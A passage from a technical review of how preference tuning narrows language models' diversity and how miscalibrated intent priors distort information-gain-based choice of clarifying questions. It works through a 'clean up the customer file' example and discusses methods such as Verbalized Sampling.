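The strength of the sharpening depends on $\alpha/\beta$, which is unknown because the study doesn't estimate $\beta$ for any model. The regression also used the average log-probability per word fragment, whereas the derivation uses the total for the whole response. If the two measures were the same, a power of 4 with $\alpha = 0.57$ would need a $\beta$ of 0.19. For responses of 100 fragments, though, 0.57 on the average corresponds to only 0.0057 on the total, so $\beta$ would have to be 0.0019. If raters do respond to the average, sharpening should be stronger for short texts, such as one-line descriptions of an intent.

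The assumption of equal usefulness fits jokes better than requests. Someone who asks for a joke about coffee doesn't need a particular joke, but a user who wants inactive customers removed has no use for a response about duplicates. A rater who doesn't know what the user wanted can still rate the four intents equally on average. But raters who settle on their own interpretation will reward it directly, which can narrow a model's answers even if the raters have no preference for familiar text.

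### Other ways that training can favour one answer

Suppose raters have the same four intents in the same proportions as the users, and each prefers a response that fits their own intent. If neither response fits, they choose at random. A response for A then beats one for C in 57.5% of comparisons, because all of the 35% of raters who mean A choose it, as do half of the 45% who mean B or D. The fitted reward is about 0.30 higher for A than for C. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, training multiplies the odds of A over C by $e^{0.30/0.1}$, or about 20. A's probability rises from 0.35 to about 0.87, even though no rater made a mistake or favoured typical text.

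Preference tuning loses minority preferences because it fits a single reward to raters who disagree. Skobelev's group cites two 2024 studies of this problem. Siththaranjan and others show that fitting one reward to such raters amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they win against the others. A Borda count is a reasonable way to choose one winner, but it doesn't measure how many people support each option, which is the information an assistant needs. Chakraborty and others argue that a single reward may be unable to represent a population with several distinct preferences.

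Training that simply maximizes reward can also make popular answers more popular. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a model that chooses among outcomes with probabilities $p$. An outcome's advantage, $a$, is its reward minus the current average reward. Under idealized training, they show that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

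Suppose a model produces four useful replies, A to D, with probabilities of 0.28, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.16, and produces useless replies the rest of the time. Useful replies earn a reward of 1 and useless ones earn 0. The average reward is 0.8, so every useful reply has an advantage of 0.2. The log-ratio of A's probability to C's grows at a rate of 0.2 × (0.28 − 0.16) = 0.024, although both earn the same reward. A gains on C because the model samples it more often, and each sample reinforces it.

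Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they call this collapse unavoidable. If all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the ratios don't change. With a KL penalty, equally rewarded answers also keep their original ratio at the optimum derived above. The collapse should therefore matter most when the penalty is weak or absent.

One correction for this narrowing divides each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in the current batch of samples. On a simple grid with four equally good regions, the standard method put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected method found all four. The distance from the target distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. The same correction would push equally rewarded intents towards equal weights, so it could improve coverage without making the weights match how often users have each intent.

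The direction of the KL divergence may matter too. The rearranged objective contains the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which heavily penalizes giving answers that are rare under the target but only mildly penalizes omitting answers that the target includes. If the users' shares were the target, a model that always returned A would have a reverse divergence of only 1.51 bits but an infinite forward divergence. A model that can match the target exactly can reach zero divergence in either direction, so the direction can matter only when the model cannot match the target.

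Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame this "mode-seeking" behaviour for the loss of diversity in models trained to reason. They remove wrong answers from a base model's distribution, keep the relative probabilities of the right ones, and train towards the result with divergences that penalize omitting right answers more heavily. Their method had better coverage than all earlier methods on a test of formal mathematical proofs. But the direction of the divergence can't be the whole explanation, because common rewards and penalty settings led to concentrated optima with either direction in a 2026 study by GX-Chen and others, cited by Skobelev's group.

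These accounts can all be true of the same model. The preference data in Zhang's study support typicality bias as one contributor, but they don't show how much of the narrowing it causes.

### Diversity before and after tuning

Researchers noticed the narrowing well before they had these explanations. Janus described it in a 2022 essay, *Mysteries of Mode Collapse*. In 2023, OpenAI published plots in which GPT-4's confidence on exam questions matched its accuracy less closely after post-training than before, though these plots measure calibration about facts, not user intents. Kirk and others reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced the diversity of summaries but did not meaningfully change the diversity of responses to instructions.

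Zhang and colleagues recently measured the diversity of one model's output at different stages of its training. They had versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, continue poems, and scored diversity as one minus the average embedding similarity between pairs of poems.

| Stage | Diversity with an ordinary prompt |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning on example responses | 20.8% |
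| After direct preference optimization | 10.8% |

Preference optimization roughly halved the diversity that remained after supervised fine-tuning, as expected from the derivation. But about 70% of the total loss of diversity occurred during supervised fine-tuning. The typicality argument as derived doesn't apply to that stage, because the model was imitating example responses and nobody compared pairs. Zhang's group suggests that fine-tuning on examples can overfit, and that the rigid format of chat prompts also restricts variety.

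According to Skobelev's group, a 2026 comparison by Karouzos and others found that diversity drops most during supervised fine-tuning in some model families and during direct preference optimization in others. In Jang's sampling tests on OLMo-2, described earlier, error increased at every stage. Developers therefore can't assume that a version of their assistant without preference tuning will produce a full list of intents.

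*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaces a block of a tuned model's layers with those of the base model. On questions with many correct answers, the mixed models gave more varied answers than the tuned ones while remaining highly accurate, in all three model families tested. This is good evidence that the changes in the weights cause the narrowing, though it doesn't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the other tuning stages.

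*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but hardly increases its preference for predictable writing when it judges text. Developers increasingly use models as raters. If this result holds generally, replacing a tuned judge with a less tuned one would do little to remove typicality bias from the training data.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) reviews several comparisons of base and tuned models. The tuned models expressed less varied concepts in less varied language, and did worse at randomness and open-ended creativity. The review concludes that adjustments during text generation don't remove these differences, because the cause lies in the training data.

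### Asking for a distribution instead of one answer

Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method from Zhang's group, tries to reverse this narrowing without retraining the model. It relies on the difference, covered earlier, between describing a distribution and sampling from it. The group reasons that even a fully collapsed model gives different replies to different prompts. A request for one joke gets the most typical joke, but a request for five jokes with probabilities gets a typical *set*, which may resemble what the base model would have produced.

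The mathematical argument for this shows only that a list of responses with probabilities could reproduce the reference distribution if it included every possible response and every probability were correct. It doesn't show that a model will write such a list, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real lists will contain errors.

One version of the standard prompt asks for samples from the full distribution, and the other asks for samples from its tails, where each response should have a probability below 0.10. Lowering this threshold makes the output more varied, which is useful for stories. In the customer file, however, all four real intents have shares of at least 0.20, so a model that followed the tail instruction exactly would leave them all out. An assistant should use the full version first and the tail version as a supplement.

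In the main creative tests, models wrote poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each type and 30 samples per prompt, generated in batches of five. Verbalized Sampling made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did. Thirty people per task also rated how similar pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One response per call | List without probabilities | List with probabilities |
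| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all the improvement for jokes, while adding probabilities produced most of it for poems and stories. Nobody knows which pattern intents would follow, so a developer would have to test lists with and without probabilities.

Two of the other tests are closer to what an intent list needs. In one, models answered 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state". Verbalized Sampling produced more of the correct answers, and almost everything on its lists was correct. The frequencies of its answers were also closer to those in a large collection of web text. When Claude 4 Sonnet wrote probabilities for all the states, the KL divergence between those probabilities and the text frequencies was only 0.12. As with the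 Wikipedia counts discussed earlier, though, how often something appears in text may not match how often users mean it.

In the other test, models played someone deciding whether to donate to a charity, and Zhang's group compared the simulated donations with those in 200 real conversations. Verbalized Sampling brought the distribution of donation amounts closer to the real one. GPT-4.1 with this prompt did about as well as a small model fine-tuned on real dialogues, and DeepSeek-R1 came even closer to the real median donation. The simulated replies were still harder to read than people's.

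In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling increased diversity 1.5 to 2 times as much in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the poems about as good overall as those produced by other methods. The basic version lowered quality somewhat, mostly in the smaller models, while versions with reasoning or several turns improved it in the larger ones. On Tulu 3, Verbalized Sampling kept diversity at around 30% after each training stage, about two thirds of the base model's level.

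Independent tests have been less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. The table shows percentage coverage after up to 10, 50 and 100 answers.

| Model and prompt | 10 answers | 50 answers | 100 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, "generate all" | 48.0 | 88.6 | 92.4 |
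| Llama 8B, Verbalized Sampling | 44.1 | 79.2 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o, "generate all" | 48.2 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4o, Verbalized Sampling | 44.5 | 68.6 | 77.6 |

Adding a request for probabilities to the plain prompt made little difference for Llama but lowered GPT-4o's coverage after 50 answers to 84.3%. An assistant that only needs a complete list may do better with the plain prompt, though it would have to get any probabilities it needed another way.

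*Creative Priming* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8. Verbalized Sampling gave more varied responses than the paper's own method, which sends the model different creative prompts written by a second, trained model. But it scored lower on quality than ordinary prompting on both GPT models (85.2 against 89.7 on GPT-5.4, and 83.2 against 90.6 on GPT-5-nano). The models were told to sample from the tails of the distribution, which may explain some of the loss. Combining the two methods gave the best results on every measure that counted both quality and diversity.

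*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) and *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describe further options for developers who can retrain a model, such as choosing training pairs in which the preferred response is good but rare, or adding a reward for diversity. These methods could make unusual intents appear more often, but rewarding rarity can also produce intents that no user has. Developers could use records of what users wanted to decide which rare intents deserve the extra weight.

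### When models are too varied

Tuned models aren't always too narrow. Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match. For the users' intents, this is the sum of the squared shares, 0.265. For the weights sharpened with a power of 4, it is about 0.50. Dividing the model's collision probability by the users' gives the collision ratio, $R$, which is 1.9 here. The model is too concentrated if $R$ is above 1 and over-dispersed, or more varied than the people it should represent, if $R$ is below 1. The inverse of the collision probability gives an effective number of choices, which is 3.8 for the users' intents and 2.0 for the sharpened weights.

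The group tested four small instruction-tuned models, two Gemma and two Qwen, on three large opinion surveys. Before any further training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, so they were clearly too concentrated. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was much closer to the respondents. On programming problems, where the researchers compared the structure of programs instead of requiring exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones.

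The researchers then fine-tuned the models on human answers. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. Fine-tuning on human programs also moved all four models' ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. This was supervised training on examples from the target population, so it doesn't contradict the finding that preference tuning narrows a model. The results show that small tuned models can regain the right amount of variety if suitable data is available.

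A little data can make things worse. On one American survey, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-2B on a small sample first pushed its ratio up to 2.22, before more examples brought it back. The paper's theory explains why both directions are possible. Averaged over repeated training runs, the excess collision probability is the sum of three parts:

$$\text{variance} + \text{squared bias} + 2\sum_i \pi_i b_i$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the target share of answer $i$, and $b_i$ is the model's average error on it. Random differences between runs and systematic errors both add to concentration. The last part can be negative, for example when the model underweights common answers, and can outweigh the other two. In a test with an artificial language, models that started from random weights were too varied with the least data and mostly too concentrated with more.

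The paper also proves that the gap in collision probability can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, measured in nats. Accurate weights therefore guarantee the right variety, but the reverse doesn't hold, because swapping the weights of two intents changes neither the collision probability nor the entropy. A company that fine-tunes an assistant on past requests should check the weights as well as the ratio.

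### How much of the evidence concerns intents

None of these measurements compares the intents that a model lists before and after preference tuning. Zhang's group studied poems, stories, jokes, donation dialogues, lists of facts and mathematics problems. Skobelev's group studied programs and survey answers, and the surveys supplied the possible answers. The customer-file figures come from applying the formula to invented conditions.

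The nearest example from an assistant's work involves wording. *Lost in the Request* (2026) used a model to reword requests to an email agent. When prompted for one rewrite at a time, the model kept reusing the same opening. The paper switched to a form of Verbalized Sampling that requested six candidates, each with a different assigned framing, and kept the candidate with the least-used opening. The intent stayed the same throughout, so this is evidence that models repeat their phrasing of requests, and an assistant should ignore phrasing when it counts intents.

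There are also reasons to expect some narrowing of intents. Obvious readings are more typical, and raters who read a request in the usual way will reward answers that fit that reading. But raters compare answers and rarely compare lists of what someone might have meant, so tuning could make a model respond to "Clean up the customer file" by removing duplicates every time while leaving it able to list all four intents when asked.

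Training on preferences or rewards also doesn't have to favour a single reading. Saparina and Lapata raised coverage by using reinforcement learning to reward recall. Their model got the full reward only if it listed the less common readings too, whereas a rater who judges one answer at a time doesn't reward it for including them.

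## How wrong priors distort information gain and question choice

A preference-tuned model tends to give the obvious reading of a request too much weight and to omit rarer ones. An assistant calculates expected information gain (EIG) from the readings the model lists and their weights, so both errors affect whether it asks a question and which one it asks.

### Three questions about the customer file

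For "Clean up the customer file", the assistant could ask any of these:

- "Should whole rows be deleted?" Users who mean A (remove duplicates) or C (delete inactive customers) say "yes".
- "Should any real customer information be lost?" Users who mean C or D (remove personal details) say "yes". Removing duplicates and fixing spelling lose nothing real.
- "Do you want duplicates removed?" Only users who mean A say "yes".

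If users answer truthfully and the assistant knows how a user with each intent would answer, a question's score is the entropy of its answer. The table gives the scores in bits for four sets of weights. The sharpened weights are those from the previous section with a power of 4.

| Weights on A / B / C / D | Delete whole rows? | Lose real information? | Remove duplicates? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
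| Users' shares: 0.35 / 0.25 / 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.971 | 0.934 |
| Sharpened: 0.68 / 0.18 / 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Equal: 0.25 each | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Sharpened, without C and D: 0.79 / 0.21 / 0 / 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |

With the sharpened weights, the assistant asks about duplicates, the intent with the highest weight. It predicts that 68% of users will say "yes" and that neither of the other questions would split users more evenly. Only 35% will actually say "yes", and both of the other questions would split users more evenly.

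Asking about duplicates instead of rows is a small mistake here, losing 0.993 − 0.934, or about 0.06 bits. Equal weights distort all three scores but lose at most 0.02 bits, because the two questions they tie for first are the best two. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (Shufaro, Benor and Mannor, 2026) makes the same point about models that recommend drug doses. A model that fits the data well can still put two neighbouring doses in the wrong order, while one that is wrong by the same amount for every dose can still recommend the best one.

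Missing intents cause a different problem. When the list contains only A and B, the question about losing information scores zero because users with either intent would answer "no". The other two questions tie because each now separates A from B. Whichever of those two the assistant asks, it will put all its weight on A or B, even though 40% of users want something else. Only the question that scored zero could reveal that intents are missing, because users who mean C or D would answer "yes", which neither A nor B predicts.

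### When the error costs more

Weighting errors do more harm when the intent the model weights most heavily is rare among the people asking. Of the privacy officers in the earlier example, 5% mean A, 5% mean B, 20% mean C and 70% mean D. For them, "Do you want personal details taken out?" yields 0.88 bits, while the question about duplicates yields only 0.29 because nineteen out of twenty officers will answer "no". Under the sharpened weights, these questions score 0.37 and 0.91, so the assistant asks about duplicates and loses 0.59 bits, ten times as much as before.

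The loss from choosing a question by its estimated score is limited by the error in the estimates. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between a question's estimated score and its true one. The chosen question's estimated score is at least as high as the best question's, and each estimate is off by at most $\Delta$, so the chosen question's true score is at most $2\Delta$ lower than the best one's. *Using Prior Studies to Design Experiments* (2026) uses this kind of argument for experiments planned with a prior estimated from earlier studies. If the estimated and true values are close for every possible design, choosing by the estimates loses little value.

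The limit is loose, though. For all senders of the customer-file request, $\Delta$ is 0.37 bits, which limits the loss from using the sharpened weights to 0.75 bits, but the loss was only 0.06 bits. For the privacy officers, the limit is 1.24 bits, which exceeds the 1 bit that a yes-or-no question can provide at most.

A developer can use the same reasoning to decide whether a prior is worth estimating. An estimated prior is guaranteed to do at least as well as a fixed baseline if the baseline's question falls short of the best one by at least $2\Delta$. For the customer file, equal weights choose a first question so close to the best that even a perfect prior would barely improve it. Where there is more to gain, accumulating records of what real users wanted would normally shrink $\Delta$.

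### How far an answer moves the true intent

So far, a question's true worth has meant its EIG for an assistant with the correct weights. An assistant with wrong weights also updates them wrongly, so it makes sense to measure how much an answer raises the assistant's weight on what the user meant.

As before, $q_i$ is the assistant's weight on intent $i$ and $\pi_i$ the share of users who have that intent. Each intent leads to one certain answer, $a_i$. The assistant predicts that answer $a$ will come up with a frequency of $q(a)$, the total weight of the intents that give it. When a user with intent $i$ replies, Bayes' rule changes the weight on $i$ from $q_i$ to $q_i/q(a_i)$. The logarithm of the weight therefore rises by $-\log_2 q(a_i)$. The average over all users is

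$$-\sum_i \pi_i \log_2 q(a_i) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log_2 q(a) = H(\pi_a) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_a\,\|\,q_a)$$

where $\pi_a$ and $q_a$ are the true and predicted distributions of answers. This quantity is the cross-entropy between them. Its first part, $H(\pi_a)$, is the question's true EIG, and its second part is never negative. A wrong prior therefore leads to a larger average gain than a correct one, because the assistant starts further behind and the answers surprise it more.

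The table shows the results for the sharpened weights. Before any question, their average log loss is 2.34 bits, compared with 1.96 for the correct weights.

| Question | True EIG | Gain for the true intent | Log loss left | Entropy left, by the assistant's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete whole rows? | 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.21 | 0.64 |
| Lose real information? | 0.97 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 0.84 |
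| Remove duplicates? | 0.93 | 1.26 | 1.08 | 0.94 |

By this measure, the question about duplicates is the best of the three because it settles whether the user means A, where the sharpened weights are most wrong. The question about rows doesn't separate A from C, so a "yes" leaves them at 0.90 and 0.10 when the correct weights are 0.64 and 0.36. The loss of 0.06 bits therefore applies only to an assistant that could correct its weights later. One that keeps its sharpened weights does slightly better by asking about the intent it weights most heavily. On either measure, the question about duplicates serves the privacy officers worse than the one about personal details. It raises the log probability of their true intent by 1.58 bits on average, compared with 2.68.

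Choudhury and colleagues describe the ideal question as the one that leaves the assistant least uncertain, averaged over the answers that people really give. When the weights are wrong, this standard favors questions that make the assistant unjustifiably confident. The question about rows is easily the best by this standard, with 0.64 bits of entropy left, but it leaves the largest log loss.

Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2023), in *Knowing what to know*, analyse how far answers move a belief when an experimenter's prior doesn't match the population. They study adaptive experiments in psychology, where each participant's answers determine the next question. The average movement is the sum of the entropy of the real answers, the KL divergence between the real and predicted answers, and a term they call hindsight, which measures how well the updated belief explains the answer. When each hypothesis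 allows only one answer to a question, hindsight is zero and the other two terms sum to the cross-entropy above. They warn that the total measures how far the belief moves but not whether it moves towards the truth.

Under the conditions of the derivation, a truthful answer never lowers the weight of the true intent, because $q(a_i)$ is at most 1. If answers are noisy but the answer model is right, the average gain is the true EIG plus the same KL divergence between the answer distributions. Go and Isaac (2022) also give this sum in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, and add that the KL divergence between the answer distributions can't exceed the one between the priors. For the customer file, the divergence is 0.38 bits between the priors and 0.33 bits between the answer distributions for the question about duplicates.

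An inaccurate answer model can turn the information gain into a loss. Suppose the assistant has the correct weights and expects one user in a hundred to answer the question about rows wrongly, but one in five does. The log weight on the true intent then falls by an average of 0.34 bits, because a wrong answer lowers it far more than a right answer raises it. Assistants run this risk when they take their answer models from a language model and never check them against people's answers.

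A missing intent also breaks the derivation, because Bayes' rule only multiplies existing weights and can't raise one from zero. An answer that fits no listed intent could alert the assistant to the gap, but if the assistant's answer model allows for a small error rate, it treats that answer as a mistake by the user and continues with the wrong intents.

### What more samples can and cannot fix

A list of $N$ hypotheses has an entropy of at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so the estimated gains of all the questions in a conversation can add up to at most $\log_2 N$ bits on average. Choudhury and colleagues aim for at least 15 hypotheses, and a list of 15 allows at most 3.9 bits. If a request had 50 equally common intents, identifying one would take 5.6 bits, or about six good yes-or-no questions. An assistant that listed only 15 of them would calculate that about four questions were enough.

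The cap also makes longer questions look less useful than they are. With only A and B on the list, reading out every option scores 0.73 bits, no more than a yes-or-no question about duplicates, so an assistant that prefers short questions would never read out the options. With all four on the list, reading them out would score 1.96 bits.

Short lists also make individual scores too low on average. Suppose the assistant draws $N$ intents independently and estimates the answer frequencies from them. Entropy is concave, so the average entropy of the estimated frequencies is lower than that of the true ones. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is certain given the intent, the shortfall is roughly $0.72/N$ bits, unless $N$ is very small or one answer is rare. Even if the intents were drawn according to the users' own shares, the question about rows would score an average of 0.82 bits with five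 intents and 0.94 with fifteen, instead of 0.993. In about 7% of lists of five, all the intents would give the same answer and the question would score zero.

The estimator in Choudhury's system has this bias too, though the bias disappears with enough samples. The random error also shrinks, as $1/\sqrt{N}$, but the estimate converges on the score for the distribution that supplies the samples. If the model samples with the sharpened weights, the scores settle at 0.81 for rows and 0.91 for duplicates. With five samples the assistant will sometimes choose the question about rows by luck, but with ten thousand it will almost always ask about duplicates. Choudhury's system removes repeats and weights the rest equally, so its estimate converges instead on the score under equal weights for everything the model produces.

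### When false confidence ends the questions

An assistant also has to decide whether to ask anything. It might act when one intent has enough weight, when the total uncertainty is low enough, or when no question scores highly enough to justify bothering the user. Under all three rules, an overconfident prior makes the assistant more likely to act without asking. In the table, a power of 8 puts a weight of 0.92 on A.

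| Weights | Top weight | Entropy (bits) | Best score of the three questions | Expected chance of error if it acts now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users' shares | 0.35 | 1.96 | 0.99 | 65% |
| Sharpened, power of 4 | 0.68 | 1.37 | 0.91 | 32% |
| Sharpened, power of 8 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 8% |

The real chance of error is 65% in every row, because the assistant would remove duplicates each time. With a power of 8, it would act without asking if its rule were to act once the top weight reaches 0.9, or to ask only when a question would yield at least half a bit of information. A rule based on consequences also fails. Reading out the four options would prevent an error for 65% of users, but the assistant's estimate is only 8%, so it won't ask if it treats a question as being as bad as a ten-point rise in the error rate.

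This does more harm than choosing a slightly worse question. With a power of 4, the assistant asks about duplicates and still gets most of the available information. With a power of 8, it gets none, and it has no answer from which it could learn that the weights were wrong.

Equal weights cause the opposite error, making the assistant overestimate how much a question will tell it. If 94% of users meant A and each other intent had 2%, the assistant would expect one bit from asking about rows. The question would yield only 0.24 bits on average, and almost everyone would have been satisfied if the assistant had removed the duplicates without asking. Those users lose a few seconds, whereas the overconfident assistant may delete the wrong things, so equal weights seem the safer mistake for actions that are hard to undo.

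Developers can also train the decision instead of setting a threshold by hand. *Dialog Policy Learning for Joint Clarification and Active Learning Queries* (Padmakumar and Mooney, 2020) trains a decision policy for a system that finds a piece of clothing from a description. The policy's inputs include the entropy of the current belief, the two highest weights, and the information gain of the best clarifying question. They also include measures of how accurately the system recognizes the attributes in the description, because the belief is more reliable when accuracy is high. In simulated conversations, the policy received a large reward for a correct guess, a large penalty for a wrong one, and a small penalty for each question.

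A policy trained this way can learn from its wrong guesses that a weight of 0.92 is much less reliable than it appears, whereas a fixed threshold stays the same after wrong guesses. But the right item was always among the candidates in these conversations. A policy for open-ended requests would also need training conversations in which the true intent was missing from the candidates, and simulated users who resemble real ones.

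### The price of a confident mistake

If the true intent is on the list, further answers can correct a bad prior, but a more lopsided prior takes more answers to correct. Suppose users give a wrong reply one time in ten and the assistant knows this. Each reply that fits C and not A then multiplies the odds of C against A by nine. With the correct weights, A leads by 1.75 to 1, so one such reply puts C ahead. Raising the weights to the power of 4 increases the lead to 9.4 to 1, and it then takes two such replies in a row to put C ahead. A power of 8 increases the lead to 88 to 1, which takes three. The number of replies needed grows with the logarithm of the odds.

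Shufaro and colleagues prove a similar result for a learner that repeatedly chooses among $K$ options and sees a success or failure each time. The prior puts $1-\epsilon$ on a wrong option and divides $\epsilon$ among the others. In an unfavourable case, the learner's loss before it identifies the best option has a lower bound proportional to $\log\left((1-\epsilon)(K-1)/\epsilon\right)$. In an example with eight chemotherapy doses and 80% of the prior on a wrong one, a learner that must be 99% sure loses at least as much as it would from about 30 treatments at a dose one step off. If 90% is enough, the minimum loss drops to that of about 15 treatments.

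The proof assumes that the learner chooses more probable options at least as often as less probable ones, which is reasonable for an assistant that acts on its best guess. It also assumes that feedback comes as noisy successes and failures. A clear answer to a well-chosen question gives an assistant much more information, so the number 30 doesn't carry over. Most importantly, the true option needs some initial weight. The minimum loss grows without limit as $\epsilon$ approaches zero, and an intent missing from the sampled list starts with zero weight.

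### Whether choosing by information gain still helps

Simulations by Sloman and colleagues suggest that EIG is still worth using instead of a fixed list of questions when the prior is bad, at least when each hypothesis determines how people answer. One set of simulations estimated a test-taker's ability from 31 questions of varying difficulty. Choosing the questions by EIG with a wrong prior eventually gave better estimates than a fixed list did with the correct prior. Another set measured how fast people forget, and EIG again beat the fixed list for every type of prior. But the fixed list with the correct prior generally did better than EIG with a badly wrong one, so in that set the prior mattered more than the choice of questions.

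Broad priors also recovered from errors faster than narrow ones in the ability test. This supports weighting hypotheses equally, as Choudhury's and Kobalczyk's groups do, provided the list of hypotheses is complete.

EIG did harm in a different task, deciding which of two formulas describes forgetting. The researchers gave each formula the correct prior of 50% but gave the formulas' adjustable parameters a wrong prior. The belief initially moved towards the wrong formula, more strongly when EIG chose the questions. A formula's predictions depend on its parameters, so the wrong prior also made the answer model wrong. EIG then favoured the questions on which those mistaken predictions differed most.

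Which of these cases applies to an assistant depends on how detailed its intents are. A, B, C and D each determine the answers to the three questions above, so errors in the weights don't affect the answer model. If the assistant merges A and C into "delete rows" and B and D into "edit cells", it has to average over the details using its own weights, so errors in those weights affect the answer model too. With the overconfident weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.10, "delete rows" starts at 0.65. When a user who means C truthfully says that some real information should be lost, the weight on "delete rows" falls to 0.33, even though that intent is right. The correct weights would have left it at 0.50. Since language models often describe intents vaguely, the more worrying results may be the ones that apply.

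Both sets of simulations assume that the truth is among the hypotheses. They also give the experimenter the right formula for predicting answers once all the details are known. Neither condition is guaranteed when the hypotheses and predictions come from a language model.

### Scores designed for wrong priors

Statisticians have developed robust versions of EIG that consider the worst case among distributions close to the assumed one. Go and Isaac illustrate their version with two blood tests. One almost never misses an illness but gives half of healthy people a positive result. The other is wrong for about 18% of people, healthy or ill. If a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of being ill, both tests have an EIG of about 0.31 bits. If the real chance is a little lower, the first test is less informative, so a cautious doctor would choose the second.

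Their score closely approximates the lowest EIG under any prior within a chosen KL divergence of the original. They also note that estimating EIG from a limited sample causes errors much like those of a slightly wrong prior, and the robust score helped with these errors too in their tests.

For the customer file, the method would not change which question the assistant asks. The EIG of a yes-or-no question with certain answers depends only on how evenly users split between yes and no. The worst nearby prior moves some weight towards the more likely answer, which lowers every score but keeps their order, because questions that began with a more even split still have one. The assistant with sharpened weights therefore still asks about duplicates. The order can change only for questions with noisy answers, like the blood tests, or with more than two possible answers.

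In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) allow the prior and the answer model to be wrong at the same time. Their score has a setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, with lower values meaning less trust in the model. When each intent determines the answer, the score reduces to the Rényi entropy of the answer, a generalization of ordinary entropy. At $\alpha = 0.5$, this entropy is $-\log_2 \sum_a q(a)^2$. Under the sharpened weights, the three questions score 0.68, 0.41 and 0.83, so the question about duplicates again ranks first.

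Their rule for updating beliefs is more useful to an assistant. It raises the answer model's probabilities to the power $\alpha$ before applying Bayes' rule, so that each answer changes the beliefs less. In the earlier example, where the assistant expected 1% wrong answers and got 20%, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 turns the average loss of 0.34 bits into a gain of 0.20. But the rule has no effect if the answer model's probabilities are all 0 or 1, because raising them to a power doesn't change them. The developer also has to choose $\alpha$ before seeing any answers.

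Abdulsamad's group also derives guarantees that account for sampling error. These hold with high probability for the robust score, but that score describes real users only if their behaviour is within the chosen KL distance of the model's. No finite KL distance includes an intent to which the model gives zero weight, and Go and Isaac explicitly exclude such intents. Neither method can therefore protect an assistant against intents missing from its list, however cautious the settings.

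*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) replaces the answer model in Bayes' rule with a loss function that can give suspicious data less influence. This method did better than ordinary EIG when some measurements were outliers or the assumed noise was wrong. The loss function it mainly uses requires derivatives with respect to the measured value, which don't exist for yes-or-no answers. A simpler version works for such answers, but it again amounts to raising the answer probabilities to a power and leaves a missing intent at zero probability.

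One study does start from a truth that no available hypothesis matches. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, consider a model that learns to predict a number from chosen measurements. Let $f^\star$ be the true function, $\bar f$ the best one available to the model and $\hat f$ the one it has learned. The squared error then splits into

$$(\hat f - f^\star)^2 = (\bar f - f^\star)^2 + (\hat f-\bar f)^2 + 2(\bar f - f^\star)(\hat f - \bar f)$$

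No choice of measurements can reduce the first part. The last part can increase or reduce the total, depending on whether the learning error points the same way as the model's built-in error. The researchers therefore select measurements that are informative, resemble the cases the model will face later, and are likely to make the two errors offset each other. In their experiments, this worked better than selecting for information alone.

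The result doesn't transfer directly to intents. It concerns squared errors in numerical predictions, and an assistant can't partly offset a missing intent with an opposite bias. The accompanying error bound also assumes that every possible measurement has some chance of being selected, but an assistant that always asks the highest-scoring question has no chance of asking the others. In the customer file example without C and D, it would never ask the question about losing real information, which would have revealed the missing intents.

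Sloman and colleagues recommend testing a prior in advance by simulating experiments on several populations. An assistant's developers could do the same with simulated users. They could vary how common each intent is, add intents the model didn't list, and check how often the assistant still finds out what the user wants.

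## What happens after the user answers, and how question-asking systems perform

Even a well-chosen question can produce false certainty, where all the weight falls on one intent that is not the user's. The earlier list for "Clean up the customer file" that contains only A (remove duplicate rows) and B (fix spelling and formatting) has sharpened weights of 0.79 and 0.21. If the user wants C (delete inactive customers), a truthful "yes" to "Should whole rows be deleted?" moves all the weight to A. The entropy is now zero, but the assistant is about to remove duplicate rows instead of inactive customers.

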